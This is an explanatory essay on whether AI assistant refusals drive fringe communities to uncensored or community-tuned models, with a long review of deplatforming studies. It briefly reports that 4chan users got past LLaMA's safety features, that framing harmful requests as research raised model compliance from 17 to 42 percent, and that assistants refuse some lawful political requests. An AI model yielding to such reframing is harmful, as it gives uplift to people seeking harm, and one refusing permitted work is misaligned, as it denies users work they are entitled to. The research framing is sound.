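# Will restricting AI assistants push fringe communities to build their own models?

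## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible text of its own. Most users choose a mainstream assistant, a popular service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its developer runs and has trained to refuse some requests. These assistants should refuse to give bomb-making instructions, for example, but they sometimes refuse lawful requests too.

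People unhappy with the restrictions on mainstream AI assistants can download models that several companies publish, run them on their own machines and alter them. An altered model may answer requests that mainstream assistants decline, which raises the worry that refusals will push fringe communities towards their own assistants. A fringe community is a group whose shared views or aims lie outside what mainstream services accept. These include neo-Nazi cells, but also anti-vaccine movements and conspiracy forums whose members plan no violence. The fear is that the assistants would repeat members' beliefs back to them, with nobody to contradict them and no company able to see what they asked.

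Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people were complaining about its refusals and talking about replacements. The Daily Dot reported that ChatGPT had declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump, on the grounds that it could not produce partisan content, and had then written one praising Joe Biden. Users of Gab, a far-right social network, were already eager for Gab to release its own chatbot. Its founder, Andrew Torba, wrote a post calling for a Christian AI to counter OpenAI's "woke" one, which the blogger Boucher mocked. Meta's LLaMA model had been available only to approved people, but it leaked in 2023, and users of the forum 4chan shared guides to running it. Many of them said they had found ways past its safety features, according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology.

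### How an assistant comes to refuse

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they shape how the model uses that knowledge by training it further on selected examples, and by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising the others.

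Refusals come largely from post-training. NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public) that the big companies employ large numbers of workers to teach models when and how to decline. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a written "constitution" of principles. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the newest version of the constitution sets some absolute limits, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

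*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers of rules. Hard rules, mostly about catastrophic risk, physical harm and lawbreaking, apply to everyone. Users can change the defaults, such as the tone, the level of detail and the point of view from which ChatGPT writes. So a fringe community could in principle get much of what it might want, such as a one-sided essay, by asking for it. OpenAI also admits that its models do not always behave as intended.

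AI assistants answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found them significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. In the example Fortune (2026) highlighted in July, Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader.

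Companies also put protections around the model, including monitoring, action against accounts, and filters that block harmful questions or answers. These protections work only if the company runs the model itself. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's chatbot or programming interface, as an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center explains, so the developer can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that determine its answers. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. A hosting site can delete its copy, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models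 only several months behind the best closed ones.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen text. It costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training costs, and it can change more than the person doing it intended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only on text about economics, with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. When asked what it thought about Black people, a right-slanted version attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination. Left-slanted versions showed some openness to political violence. Training on musical taste had a similar effect. A community's model could therefore acquire positions on subjects the community never wrote about, though they might not be the positions it expected.

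### Three kinds of model that people confuse

An **uncensored model** is an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse few or no requests, without adding any ideology. It will write either a racist tract or a rebuttal of one on request. Rinaldo Nazzaro, founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base, pointed followers to a model of this general sort, according to 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI*.

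A **community-tuned model** is fine-tuned on a community's own texts so that it answers from that community's viewpoint without being prompted to. It may still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The alternative-health site Natural News has one such project. Respectful Insolence (2023), a blog critical of quack medicine, quoted the announcement, in which the site promised a downloadable chatbot less open to censorship by "Big Tech, Big Government and Big Pharma".

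An **instructed persona** requires no further training. Somebody writes instructions for what an existing chatbot should believe and how it should talk, and the software sends them to the model along with the user's messages. This takes minutes to do or undo. If the underlying model belongs to another company, it may still refuse what that company built it to refuse.

Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of chatbot they are looking at. Gab's chatbots, the best known of which is Arya, are an example. The Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, writes that Gab trained the model behind its simulated Adolf Hitler and other characters on posts from Gab, which would make the model community-tuned. But written instructions alone can also produce a character of that type, so its answers do not show whether the model was trained this way. Common terms do not distinguish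 the kinds either. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) defines "fringe chatbots" as systems outside mainstream platforms or safeguards that may be "intentionally configured or weakly moderated". The label suits the paper's purposes, but it covers all three kinds.

The main concern with an uncensored model is uplift, the help it gives beyond what a person could find by ordinary search. A community-tuned model or an instructed persona raises a different concern, that months of agreement may strengthen the beliefs of someone who already half-accepts the doctrine. A community could create both risks by fine-tuning an uncensored model on its own texts.

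### The chain of claims

"Restricting assistants will drive fringe communities to build their own" sounds like a single prediction. It is really five:

1. Members of the community meet refusals that matter to them.
2. They look for a substitute.
3. The community can make one or obtain one.
4. Members actually use it.
5. The result is worse than if they had stayed with the mainstream assistant.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If, for illustration, each of the first four had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all four being true would be only about 41%. That figure doesn't account for whether the outcome would be bad.

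A refusal from an AI assistant is often a weak reason to stop using it. A member of a conspiracy forum who uses ChatGPT for cover letters and recipes may never be refused, and another may be refused and not care. Even someone who minds has easier options than changing assistants, and the easiest is to reword the request. In a pilot test of 27 models, run by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism and published by the Combating Terrorism Center, models went along with 17 percent of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful and 42 percent of the same requests when it was research. This is a safety problem, but it also gives users less reason to leave.

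Still, refusals do shift some demand to other models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated how much users care about quality and about refusals, using data from LMArena, a site where people type a request, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Closed models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more, which let weaker open models compete for the risky requests. The finding supports the claim that people who meet refusals will take a substitute. A large reservation is that LMArena users already have the substitute on the screen, so they don't have to look for it, install it or give up anything else.

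The evidence from people who already run their own models is more mixed. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open models at home. Members complained of "paternalistic" safety filters, but they also wanted privacy, a model that would not change without warning, and freedom from metered fees. The uses they gave for uncensored models ranged from horror stories to erotic role-play, which have little to do with political extremism. So some people would run their own models even if mainstream assistants refused nothing. The same may be true of communities, since a movement might want its own assistant for money, prestige or privacy.

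A community that has its own model still has to get members to use it. Lee and colleagues found that a steep learning curve and weaker performance than the closed systems put people off. Their data end in January 2025, and both obstacles have shrunk since then but remain. They also studied a forum of enthusiasts, and the ordinary follower of an anti-vaccine channel will probably put up with less. A community with a finished chatbot on its website spares people the installation, but it still has to persuade them to open that site when the assistant already on their phone handles most of what they need.

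### Worse than what?

The last claim in the chain, and the one people most often skip, is that restrictions lead to more harm than looser rules would have. Showing that a community's own assistant does harm is not enough to establish this, because under looser rules the mainstream assistant would itself have answered some of the requests it now refuses.

A little algebra makes this clearer. Take the people in a community who meet a refusal that matters to them, and suppose that a share *m* of them move to the community's own assistant. Let *a* be the average harm from a person who moves, *c* the harm from one who meets refusals and stays, and *b* the harm from the same average person had the mainstream assistant been more permissive. Refusals backfire only if

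*m·a* + (1 − *m*)·*c* > *b*, which (when *a* is larger than *c*) means *m* > (*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

If the harms were 5 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 1 for *c*, more than a quarter of these people would have to move before refusals did more harm than good. If the community's assistant is no worse than a permissive mainstream one would have been, the worry cannot come true however many people move, provided that refusals do some good among those who stay. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody would move under looser rules. It also puts a parent misled about vaccines on the same scale as a man who gets help with a weapon. But it does show that answering the question requires knowing what refusals achieve among those who stay, as well as how many people leave.

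Part of the harm might be that AI use becomes harder to monitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves activity from places that auditors can partly see to places with minimal oversight. This is the worry in its most general form, but Gomes's evidence comes from other settings, such as chip smuggling under export controls and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that people get round restrictions, but those employees were turning to public services, whereas the worry about fringe communities is that people will leave public services to build their own models.

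### The nearest studied case

The worry has a precedent in social media, where companies have been expelling fringe figures and communities for years. Deplatforming is the removal of a person, community or website from an online service. In August 2018 Apple, Facebook, YouTube and Spotify removed most or all content by Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind Infowars. Jones went to the social networks Gab and Parler and to a video site of his own. Gab and Parler are alternative platforms, or alt-tech, which have looser rules and take in people banned elsewhere.

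The argument over such bans resembles the argument over refusals. Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci and Ethan Zuckerman, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Alt-Tech Logic*, judge that removing people like Jones probably limits the spread of their ideas, but could also isolate their most devoted followers together and radicalise them further. Research on bans bears on three relevant questions: how much of its audience a banned person or community keeps, whether those who remain become more extreme, and where people migrate. Migration helps show whether people will seek out and use a substitute. Audience size and extremity both affect whether the outcome is worse, and they can have opposite effects, since a smaller group may also be angrier.

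The comparison has an obvious weak point, since a ban removes a person from a platform and a refusal only turns down a request. Jones lost YouTube channels with 2.5 million subscribers. Someone whom Claude refuses keeps the account and can ask for something else a minute later. Claude may not even refuse the whole request, because its constitution, in a passage thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, allows it to decline only part of a task. AI companies also close accounts, and only the users they block are in anything like Jones's position. Dukić and colleagues rightly list account blocking separately from refusal.

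## How much of its audience does a banned community keep, and where do people go?

When a platform bans a well-known figure or community, a committed minority of the audience often follows to another site, but most of the casual audience does not. The size of that minority depends partly on whether another site is ready to host it. This bears on whether people restricted by AI assistants would look for a substitute and keep using it.

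No single source of data shows everywhere a banned community's members go. Facebook can track what a banned group's followers do on Facebook, but not what they do on Telegram, a messaging app with little moderation. A researcher who collects posts from an alternative platform sees who arrived there and misses everyone who went elsewhere or gave up. Studies disagree partly because they use data from different platforms.

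### Interest in a banned influencer

The broadest study avoids this problem by measuring public interest outside the platforms. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, examined 165 deplatforming events between 2016 and 2021. These affected 101 people, including Alex Jones and the British commentator Katie Hopkins. The researchers found the bans through headlines posted on Reddit, confirmed each one in a news report, and then looked up how often people searched for the person on Google and opened their Wikipedia page. Someone who follows Jones from YouTube to Gab may still look him up, so these measures capture some of the interest that moves to other platforms.

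A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because interest in most public figures fades anyway. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, with people whom the platforms had not yet banned as the comparison group:

*effect of the ban* = (change among the banned) − (change among the not yet banned).

The analysis uses logarithms, so it compares proportional changes rather than absolute ones. Suppose searches for a banned influencer drop from 100 to 30 over a year, while searches for people not yet banned drop from 100 to 80. The expected figure without the ban is 80, so the ban accounts for the fall from 80 to 30, or about 63%.

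Twelve months after the ban, Google searches were an estimated 63% lower (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views an estimated 43% lower (24% to 57%). Interest jumped in the month of the ban and then declined steadily.

After bans for misinformation or platform manipulation, the remaining attention was about 60% smaller on Google and 49% smaller on Wikipedia than after bans for other reasons. So if another sort of ban left someone with 50 of every 100 searches, a misinformation ban would leave about 20. Bans for hate, harassment or incitement showed no clear difference. The misinformation result rests on only 23 bans, and the interval for Google runs from 8% to 82%, so it is decent evidence that these bans reduce attention more, but poor evidence of how much more.

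The best-known third of the influencers also lost proportionally more than the rest. Temporary and permanent bans did not differ significantly, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that platforms consider temporary ones. The null result is weak support for this suggestion, because their interval is wide enough that a temporary ban might leave more than twice as many Google searches as a permanent one.

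Platforms tend to ban people during a scandal, and the scandal also affects interest in them. The researchers argue that it can only increase interest, so the true effect of the bans must be at least as large as their estimate. That is probably right for the first few months but less obvious over a year, because a scandal can also lose someone a book deal or a regular television slot, and people with less work attract fewer searches.

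A bigger limitation is that searches and page views mostly come from people who have just run into a name. A devoted listener who has bookmarked Jones's website has no need to search for him or read his Wikipedia page. The researchers suspect that bans work best on this "spontaneous" attention and less well on people who go out of their way to find someone. A fall of 63% could therefore leave the core audience almost unchanged.

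### The followers who stay behind

Tracking what happens to followers requires data on individuals, and the companies have most of it. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied six mass removals on the platform. In each, Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once, so that no surviving account could tell the others where to regroup. They then followed 26,359 people from the audience, defined as anyone who had viewed more than four posts by the removed members in the previous month or had interacted with them directly.

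After the removals, audience members saw an average of nearly half a hateful post fewer per day, down about a tenth from 4.9. The drop remained when Thomas and Wahedi excluded everything the removed members had posted, so deleting those posts doesn't fully explain it. Audience members also interacted less with one another.

After the removals, people who had seen little of the organisation reduced their contact with hateful content. The quarter who had seen the most at first viewed and posted more of it, and interacted more with the rest of the audience. Within two months this backlash had reversed, and they were viewing and posting less hateful content than they would have without the removals.

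It is unclear what the closest followers did after those two months. Thomas and Wahedi read the initial backlash as a sign that these followers had no other place to meet the organisation, because people with a good substitute would have gone quiet on Facebook immediately. They add that if the organisation had still been reaching its followers elsewhere, those who remained on Facebook would have kept posting hateful material. This argument is plausible for the outer audience but weaker for the inner circle, because in Facebook data a follower who has moved his hateful posts to Telegram looks the same as one who has lost interest. The longer dataset also covers only 73 days, including the days before the removals, so "longer term" here means weeks.

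Twitter's removal of the Proud Boys, a violent American far-right group, in August 2018 had little effect on the cohesion of the group's supporters, according to Zhong and Zhang's *Subdued but Unbroken* (2025). They analysed more than 12 million tweets by about nine thousand supporters, from a year before the removal to a year after it. They measured cohesion by how much the supporters posted for the cause, how often they retweeted one another or shared the same links and hashtags, and how strongly they identified with the group. The removal may also have prompted supporters to look for contacts in wider networks.

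Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Facebook's audience included people who had only seen five posts, whereas Zhong and Zhang selected supporters. Twitter also removed the group's official accounts but left supporters' own accounts in place, so they could continue as a community on Twitter.

### Who moves, and who keeps a foot in both places

Reddit's bans are the best cases for studying migration because Reddit closes whole communities, called subreddits, but usually lets the members keep their accounts. Members then decide separately whether to join the community's new home and whether to stay on the rest of Reddit.

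*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) models whether members of a banned community move to another site, and then whether those who move stay active on Reddit too. It covers two subreddits: r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to mock overweight people. The researchers identified movers by looking for the same username on both sites. Movers are not a random sample of members, which would distort conclusions about who stays active on both sites, so the model corrects for this.

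Members were more likely to start posting on the new site if their posts before the ban had been more toxic and more emotional, or if they already spent time in similar subreddits. Members with a wide range of interests were less likely to move, presumably because they could still follow their other interests on Reddit. Contact with people who had already joined the new site made no clear difference to whether members moved.

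It made a large difference to the next one. Among those who moved, people with more contacts of that kind were more likely to keep posting on Reddit as well, and so were people with wider interests. The more toxic movers from r/The_Donald were less likely to remain on Reddit. These are correlations, and the method misses anyone who changed names or only read. The pattern is still plausible, because people with wider interests on Reddit have more reason to keep using it alongside the new site.

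Someone who uses ChatGPT for many everyday tasks is like a Reddit member with many hobbies, and may start using a community's chatbot without giving up ChatGPT.

Communities differ as much as individuals do. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned in 2015, with r/GreatAwakening, which it banned in 2018. The second was the largest subreddit for QAnon, the conspiracy theory in which a secret cabal of powerful child abusers plots against Trump. Many members of both went to Voat, an unmoderated near-copy of Reddit that closed in December 2020. The researchers' estimates, with the "about" figures worked out from their totals, are as follows:

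| What members did after the ban | GreatAwakening | FatPeopleHate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 17% | 65% |
| Stayed on Reddit and also joined Voat | about 41% | about 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 32% | 4% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | about 10% | about 16% |

QAnon followers who left Reddit altogether posted nearly as much on Voat as they had before, while the other groups of movers posted less. The QAnon community also rebuilt more of its old social ties. Of the pairs of members who had commented on the same posts on Reddit, 16.7% did so again on Voat, well above the rate expected by chance. The figure for FatPeopleHate was 9.4%, which could be due to chance.

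Monti and colleagues suggest that a conspiracy theory becomes part of its followers' identity, whereas mocking strangers is more of a pastime. They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation. Voat was very small in 2015, but by 2018 it was much larger and already had several QAnon communities, so QAnon followers had a better place to go. With only one community of each kind to compare, we can't separate the two explanations.

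The QAnon estimate may also be too high. The researchers could match only some members by username, so they counted newcomers to the relevant Voat communities for six months after each ban and assumed that any increase over the earlier rate came from Reddit. That increase would also include QAnon followers who came from Facebook or had only just discovered the theory.

Many people didn't need Voat because the easiest substitute for a banned forum was another forum on Reddit. Among the QAnon members whom the researchers could match and who still used Reddit, 70% took part in r/The_Donald after the ban and 38% in r/conspiracy. Similarly, when an AI assistant refuses a request, the easiest response is to reword it.

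People who can keep using the old service also seem less attached to the new one. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that users of the alternative platform Gettr were more likely to stay on it if Twitter had banned them than if they were active on both platforms. Someone whose request an AI assistant refuses can normally keep using the assistant, just as the users active on both platforms could keep using Twitter.

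The share of posts that discuss migration can be a poor measure of it, because that share can fall while activity on the new site grows. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, September 2026) compared Voat posts from the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. In Voat's FatPeopleHate community, activity rose from 180 posts and comments to 46,750, while the share that discussed moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. The number of such items still rose, from about 7 to about 260, but most of the new activity was about other subjects. In the QAnon community, activity grew almost tenfold, and the share that discussed moving did not clearly change.

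The figures on talk of moving are rough. One person classified 609 items by hand, and Ahmed's automatic detector for such talk was wrong about four out of five times it flagged something. Ahmed also did not match users across the two sites. But the basic warning is sound, and it applies to the Gab users who demanded their own chatbot in 2023. Their demands show that some people wanted one, but give almost no indication of how many would use it.

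### January 2021

The largest test came after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and Instagram banned Trump, and Twitter removed many other accounts in what researchers call the Great Deplatforming. On 11 January Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which had around 2.3 million daily users.

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) tracks the daily posting of 762 survey respondents on Twitter. Their posting had been rising before the removals, then began to decline slightly. Both the rise and the reversal were steeper among people with more extreme views, with little sign of a difference between left and right. But the removals came at the end of an election campaign, when political posting would probably have slowed anyway. The slowdown also doesn't show whether people posted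 less overall or moved to other platforms.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses data from panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track what they do on their computers and phones. The data let the researchers follow people from site to site, including those who read but didn't post. They compared 344 panel members who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but hardly used Parler.

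While Parler was down, the chance that one of its users visited it on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points on phones and 7.4 on desktop computers. The chance that the same people visited another fringe site, such as Gab, Rumble or Telegram, rose by 15.9 points on phones and 10.9 on computers. Their total fringe activity changed little, and the change was not statistically significant. Across the whole panel, more people used fringe sites during the shutdown than before it.

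When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, the site lost its users for six weeks and its competitors gained users. The samples are small enough that a modest net reduction in the use of fringe services could have gone unnoticed, and the weeks after the riot were not typical. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the field that people will replace one fringe service with another, because it covers many destinations at once and doesn't depend on matching usernames.

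Parler's users found a substitute because they had already chosen a fringe site once, knew that others existed, and could download several similar apps for free. Much of the interest in banned influencers disappeared because many people who came across Jones on YouTube, for example, had never gone looking for him. In this respect, the ordinary user of a mainstream AI assistant is closer to the YouTube viewer, and a person who already runs an uncensored model at home is closer to the Parler user.

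Parler returned on another hosting service on 25 February 2021, but a review from the Social Science Research Council later listed it among the far-right "hotspots" that had disappeared completely.

### Taking away a website's suppliers

A community with its own website is beyond the reach of Facebook's or Reddit's moderators, but it still depends on other companies. *Bad Gateway* (Squire, 2023), a report for the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes three kinds of supplier. A registrar provides the site's address, such as example.com. A hosting company stores its pages. A security company protects it from denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with fake traffic until real visitors cannot get in. Controversial sites have many enemies, so losing that protection can be as bad as losing the host.

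The neo-Nazi blog the Daily Stormer shows how much suppliers can damage a site by dropping it. After the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville in August 2017, its founder, Andrew Anglin, published articles mocking the victims, including a woman who had been killed. GoDaddy, Google and Tucows refused in turn to register the site's address, and the security company Cloudflare dropped it too. Anglin found new suppliers, lost them, and changed the address at least 16 times. By late November 2017 the site's ranking had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level on one of the two lists Squire used, and for most of 2020 it barely appeared on that list.

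Those lists rank the million most popular websites, one based on requests for web addresses and the other largely on data from people who had installed a browser add-on. They are a poor substitute for visitor counts. Search engines may have been demoting the sites during the same period, which would also lower their ranks. Squire chose four cases whose owners had decided to carry on, so the report cannot show how often owners give up.

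According to the Social Science Research Council, an early consensus held that after Charlottesville this kind of pressure had wrecked the American far right's ability to mobilise. The case of Kiwi Farms is the best reason to doubt that such pressure works in general.

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass individuals, often transgender or autistic people. In August 2022 someone from the forum made a false report of murder that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the site, and Cloudflare did so on 3 September. Its Russian replacement, DDoS-Guard, dropped the site two days later. By 18 September every version of the forum was offline. It returned after about a week. In late October it went offline again when Zayo, which carries long-distance internet traffic, blocked it, but it was back within a week.

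*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compares activity on the forum in the months before and after Cloudflare's decision, using public posts the researchers had been copying for years. The decision first brought the forum publicity. Searches for it rose sevenfold, and visits doubled the next day. When the site went down, members moved quickly to its Telegram channel, and most of that activity returned when the site came back. The study found no measurable shift to the forum's main rival, Lolcow Farm. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen to about half their earlier level.

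Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, against about half of the core members, who had written 80% of the posts. The 87% is inflated because the two groups together include all 57,589 people who had posted on the forum since 2013, so someone who wrote one comment in 2015 and never came back would count as having left. The halving of daily activity is a much better measure of the takedown's effect. Core members probably were more likely to stay than casual users, but this calculation exaggerates the difference.

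Some of the losses were temporary. Vu and colleagues note that the forum later returned to its earlier level of activity, before further disruption pushed it mainly onto the dark web between May and July 2023. The dark web requires a special browser, which is a much bigger obstacle for casual visitors than for regulars.

Joshua Moon, the owner of Kiwi Farms, learned to run the forum without the companies that had dropped him. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, uses Moon's public messages to trace how he bought servers, spread them over several countries and wrote his own protection against attacks, which he called KiwiFlare. When a fault at Cloudflare took down X, ChatGPT and a good part of the web for several hours on 18 November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed up. The takedown had made Moon harder to cut off again, but Yen doesn't conclude that it backfired, since the site had lost traffic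 and visibility.

### What makes a loss last

The imageboard 8chan, a forum for anonymous posts and pictures, lost its address twice. In January 2015 a registrar cancelled the address because the site was hosting images of child sexual abuse. The founder persuaded the registrar to forward visitors to a new address, and the site regained its ranking in less than a month. In August 2019, after a gunman had posted his manifesto there before a massacre in El Paso, Cloudflare and Tucows dropped the site without forwarding its visitors. Its ranking fell to half or less, and it never recovered, even after the site returned in November as 8kun. The lack of forwarding was not the only difference, since in 2019 the site was also offline for months and had become notorious. But the comparison fits Squire's finding that sites recover faster when visitors know where to go next.

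Advance warning of a ban has a similar effect. Reddit restricted r/The_Donald for months before banning it in June 2020, and by then its members had a working replacement. They avoided a chaotic search for a new site, but Squire estimates that the replacement drew only about 20% as many users as the subreddit had.

A banned community's regular visitors will usually return after a week-long outage, so outages have to be long or frequent to drive them away for good. The Daily Stormer kept losing its web address before its traffic could recover, and eventually even its regular visitors dwindled. People who used to come across a community while reading something else are harder to win back, however well the owner runs the new site, because an independent website has no recommendation system to show it to them.

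Costs also matter. Nicholas Fuentes, a white nationalist who broadcasts a nightly show, lost his YouTube channel in February 2020 and moved to DLive, a smaller streaming service, where viewers gave him more than $114,000 in about nine months. DLive banned him after the Capitol riot. With no free service left, he had a developer build his own, which saved money by using viewers' computers to help distribute the video. The service survived, and dozens of other streamers joined it. Fuentes's nightly audience there was in the thousands, after reaching tens of thousands on DLive.

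To succeed, pressure on a site also has to last longer than its operators' efforts to keep it running. In the Kiwi Farms case, campaign tweets fell from nearly 900 on the busiest day to almost none within two weeks of Cloudflare's decision, while Moon was still working on his servers. By mid-January 2023, several of the big network companies that had blocked the forum had stopped. Yen thinks most sites lack anyone with the skill or stubbornness to do what Moon did, and that is probably true. A community that wants its own AI assistant also needs such a person, unless it can download an assistant that somebody else has built.

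## Do the people who remain become more extreme?

Some of the people who remain do become more extreme, but the measured changes are mostly modest and vary by community. Nearly all the evidence comes from software that scores what people write before and after a ban. These scores are a fair guide to how people talk, but they don't reliably show what people do.

### Two communities that built their own websites

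Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. On 26 February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting, and the community moved to thedonald.win. On 7 November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe that their looks doom them to rejection and loneliness, and a leading member set up incels.co. The researchers collected over 6 million posts by more than 138,000 users from the 120 days before and after each date.

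They drew one straight line through the daily figures before the date and another through the figures after it, leaving out 15 days on either side because activity was erratic then. The gap between the two lines at the date itself is the estimated effect. This method allows for existing trends, which is important here because r/Incels had been growing fast. The fitted lines imply these daily figures just before and just after each move:

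| Per day | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 to 12,230 (down 54%) | 4,840 to 2,190 (down 55%) |
| Active users | 7,590 to 2,820 (down 63%) | 960 to 180 (down 81%) |
| Newcomers | 215 to 137 (down 36%) | 225 to 10 (down 96%) |

Daily posts per user rose by about one on thedonald.win and seven on incels.co, because the heavy posters moved there from Reddit and the casual ones mostly didn't. The researchers looked for people with the same username on the old and new sites, and found 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been heavy posters on Reddit. Those from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts in the 120 days, compared with 37 for all users of the forum. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less among the incels.

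The researchers add that the most active quarter of matched users cut their posting by about three-quarters, and they take this as a sign that the ban did not "ignite" a dedicated core. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who post an unusual amount in one four-month period tend to post less in the next, whether or not anyone bans their forum.

### Measuring radicalisation from words

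Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also looked for two warning signs of radicalisation. One is fixation, an angry preoccupation with a person or cause. The other is group identification, a strong attachment to one's own side and distance from everyone else.

To measure fixation, the researchers listed words that were much more common in each community than on Reddit in general, then picked out by hand those that named the community's usual targets. These included "democrats", "communist" and "antifa" for r/The_Donald, and "women" and "feminism" for r/Incels. They counted how often members used these words, and measured anger and toxicity in the posts that contained them. They measured anger using lists of angry words, and toxicity using Google's Perspective software, which scores a comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. A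 post counted as toxic if it scored above 0.8. To measure group identification, they counted words like "we" and "they".

In the Trump community, which seemed to radicalise, the share of these posts that were toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, from about 2% to about 3%, and the use of "we" words rose by a third. The use of "they" words and fixation words, which are also signs of radicalisation, first fell, by 18% and 44% respectively, and then climbed. Among the incels, toxicity and pronouns showed no clear change, and fixation words became less common.

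All of these measure tone or vocabulary. A polite argument for expelling an ethnic minority could get a low toxicity score, and "we" counts the same in "we must fight" as in "we had pizza". The use of fixation words also changes with the news, since a Trump forum will talk about Democrats more when an election is near.

Leaving Reddit also changes what people are allowed to write. Someone who avoided slurs on Reddit for fear of a ban can use them on thedonald.win without having changed his views. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because the community lost Reddit's moderation. If so, members' views may not have changed, though newcomers to the site would still see them expressed more harshly.

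### Did people change, or did the moderate ones leave?

A group can become more extreme on average without any of its members changing. Take a hypothetical forum with 80 moderate members, 1% of whose posts are toxic, and 20 hard-liners, 10% of whose posts are. If everyone posts equally often, 2.8% of the forum's posts are toxic. If a ban then drives away 60 of the moderates and nobody else, the share rises to 5.5%, although the remaining members behave as before. The number of toxic posts still falls, from 280 to 220 if each member writes 100 posts.

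Researchers call this selection. It matters for judging a ban, because the ban didn't cause the extremism of people who were already hard-liners. Following the same people across the move helps separate selection from change. In the Trump community, the matched users' share of toxic posts rose by about a third, their use of "we" by 20% and their use of "they" by 8%, so selection can't explain the whole rise. The matched incels' toxicity and use of hostile words each rose by 10%. The rise in toxicity could be chance in such a small group, but the rise in hostile words was clear.

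The figure of a third is probably too high, because it covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post on each site, and most people posted less after moving. Someone who wrote two toxic posts out of 100 on Reddit and one out of 25 on the new site would have doubled their share. If none of the 25 had been toxic, they would have been left out of the comparison. The rise itself is probably real, though, because an analysis of all the matched users' posts also suggested that the Trump supporters' language had become more radical.

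Matching shows that the same people changed, but not that the ban caused the change. The 120 days after r/The_Donald moved included the start of the pandemic and the killing of George Floyd. The main results held when the researchers excluded the weeks after the killing, but they couldn't exclude the pandemic because it covered almost the whole period. Researchers need a comparison group to rule out such events as the cause.

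### Members who stayed on Reddit

On 29 June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits for promoting hate. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones, comparing their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban and the seven months after. About 15.6% stopped posting on Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average.

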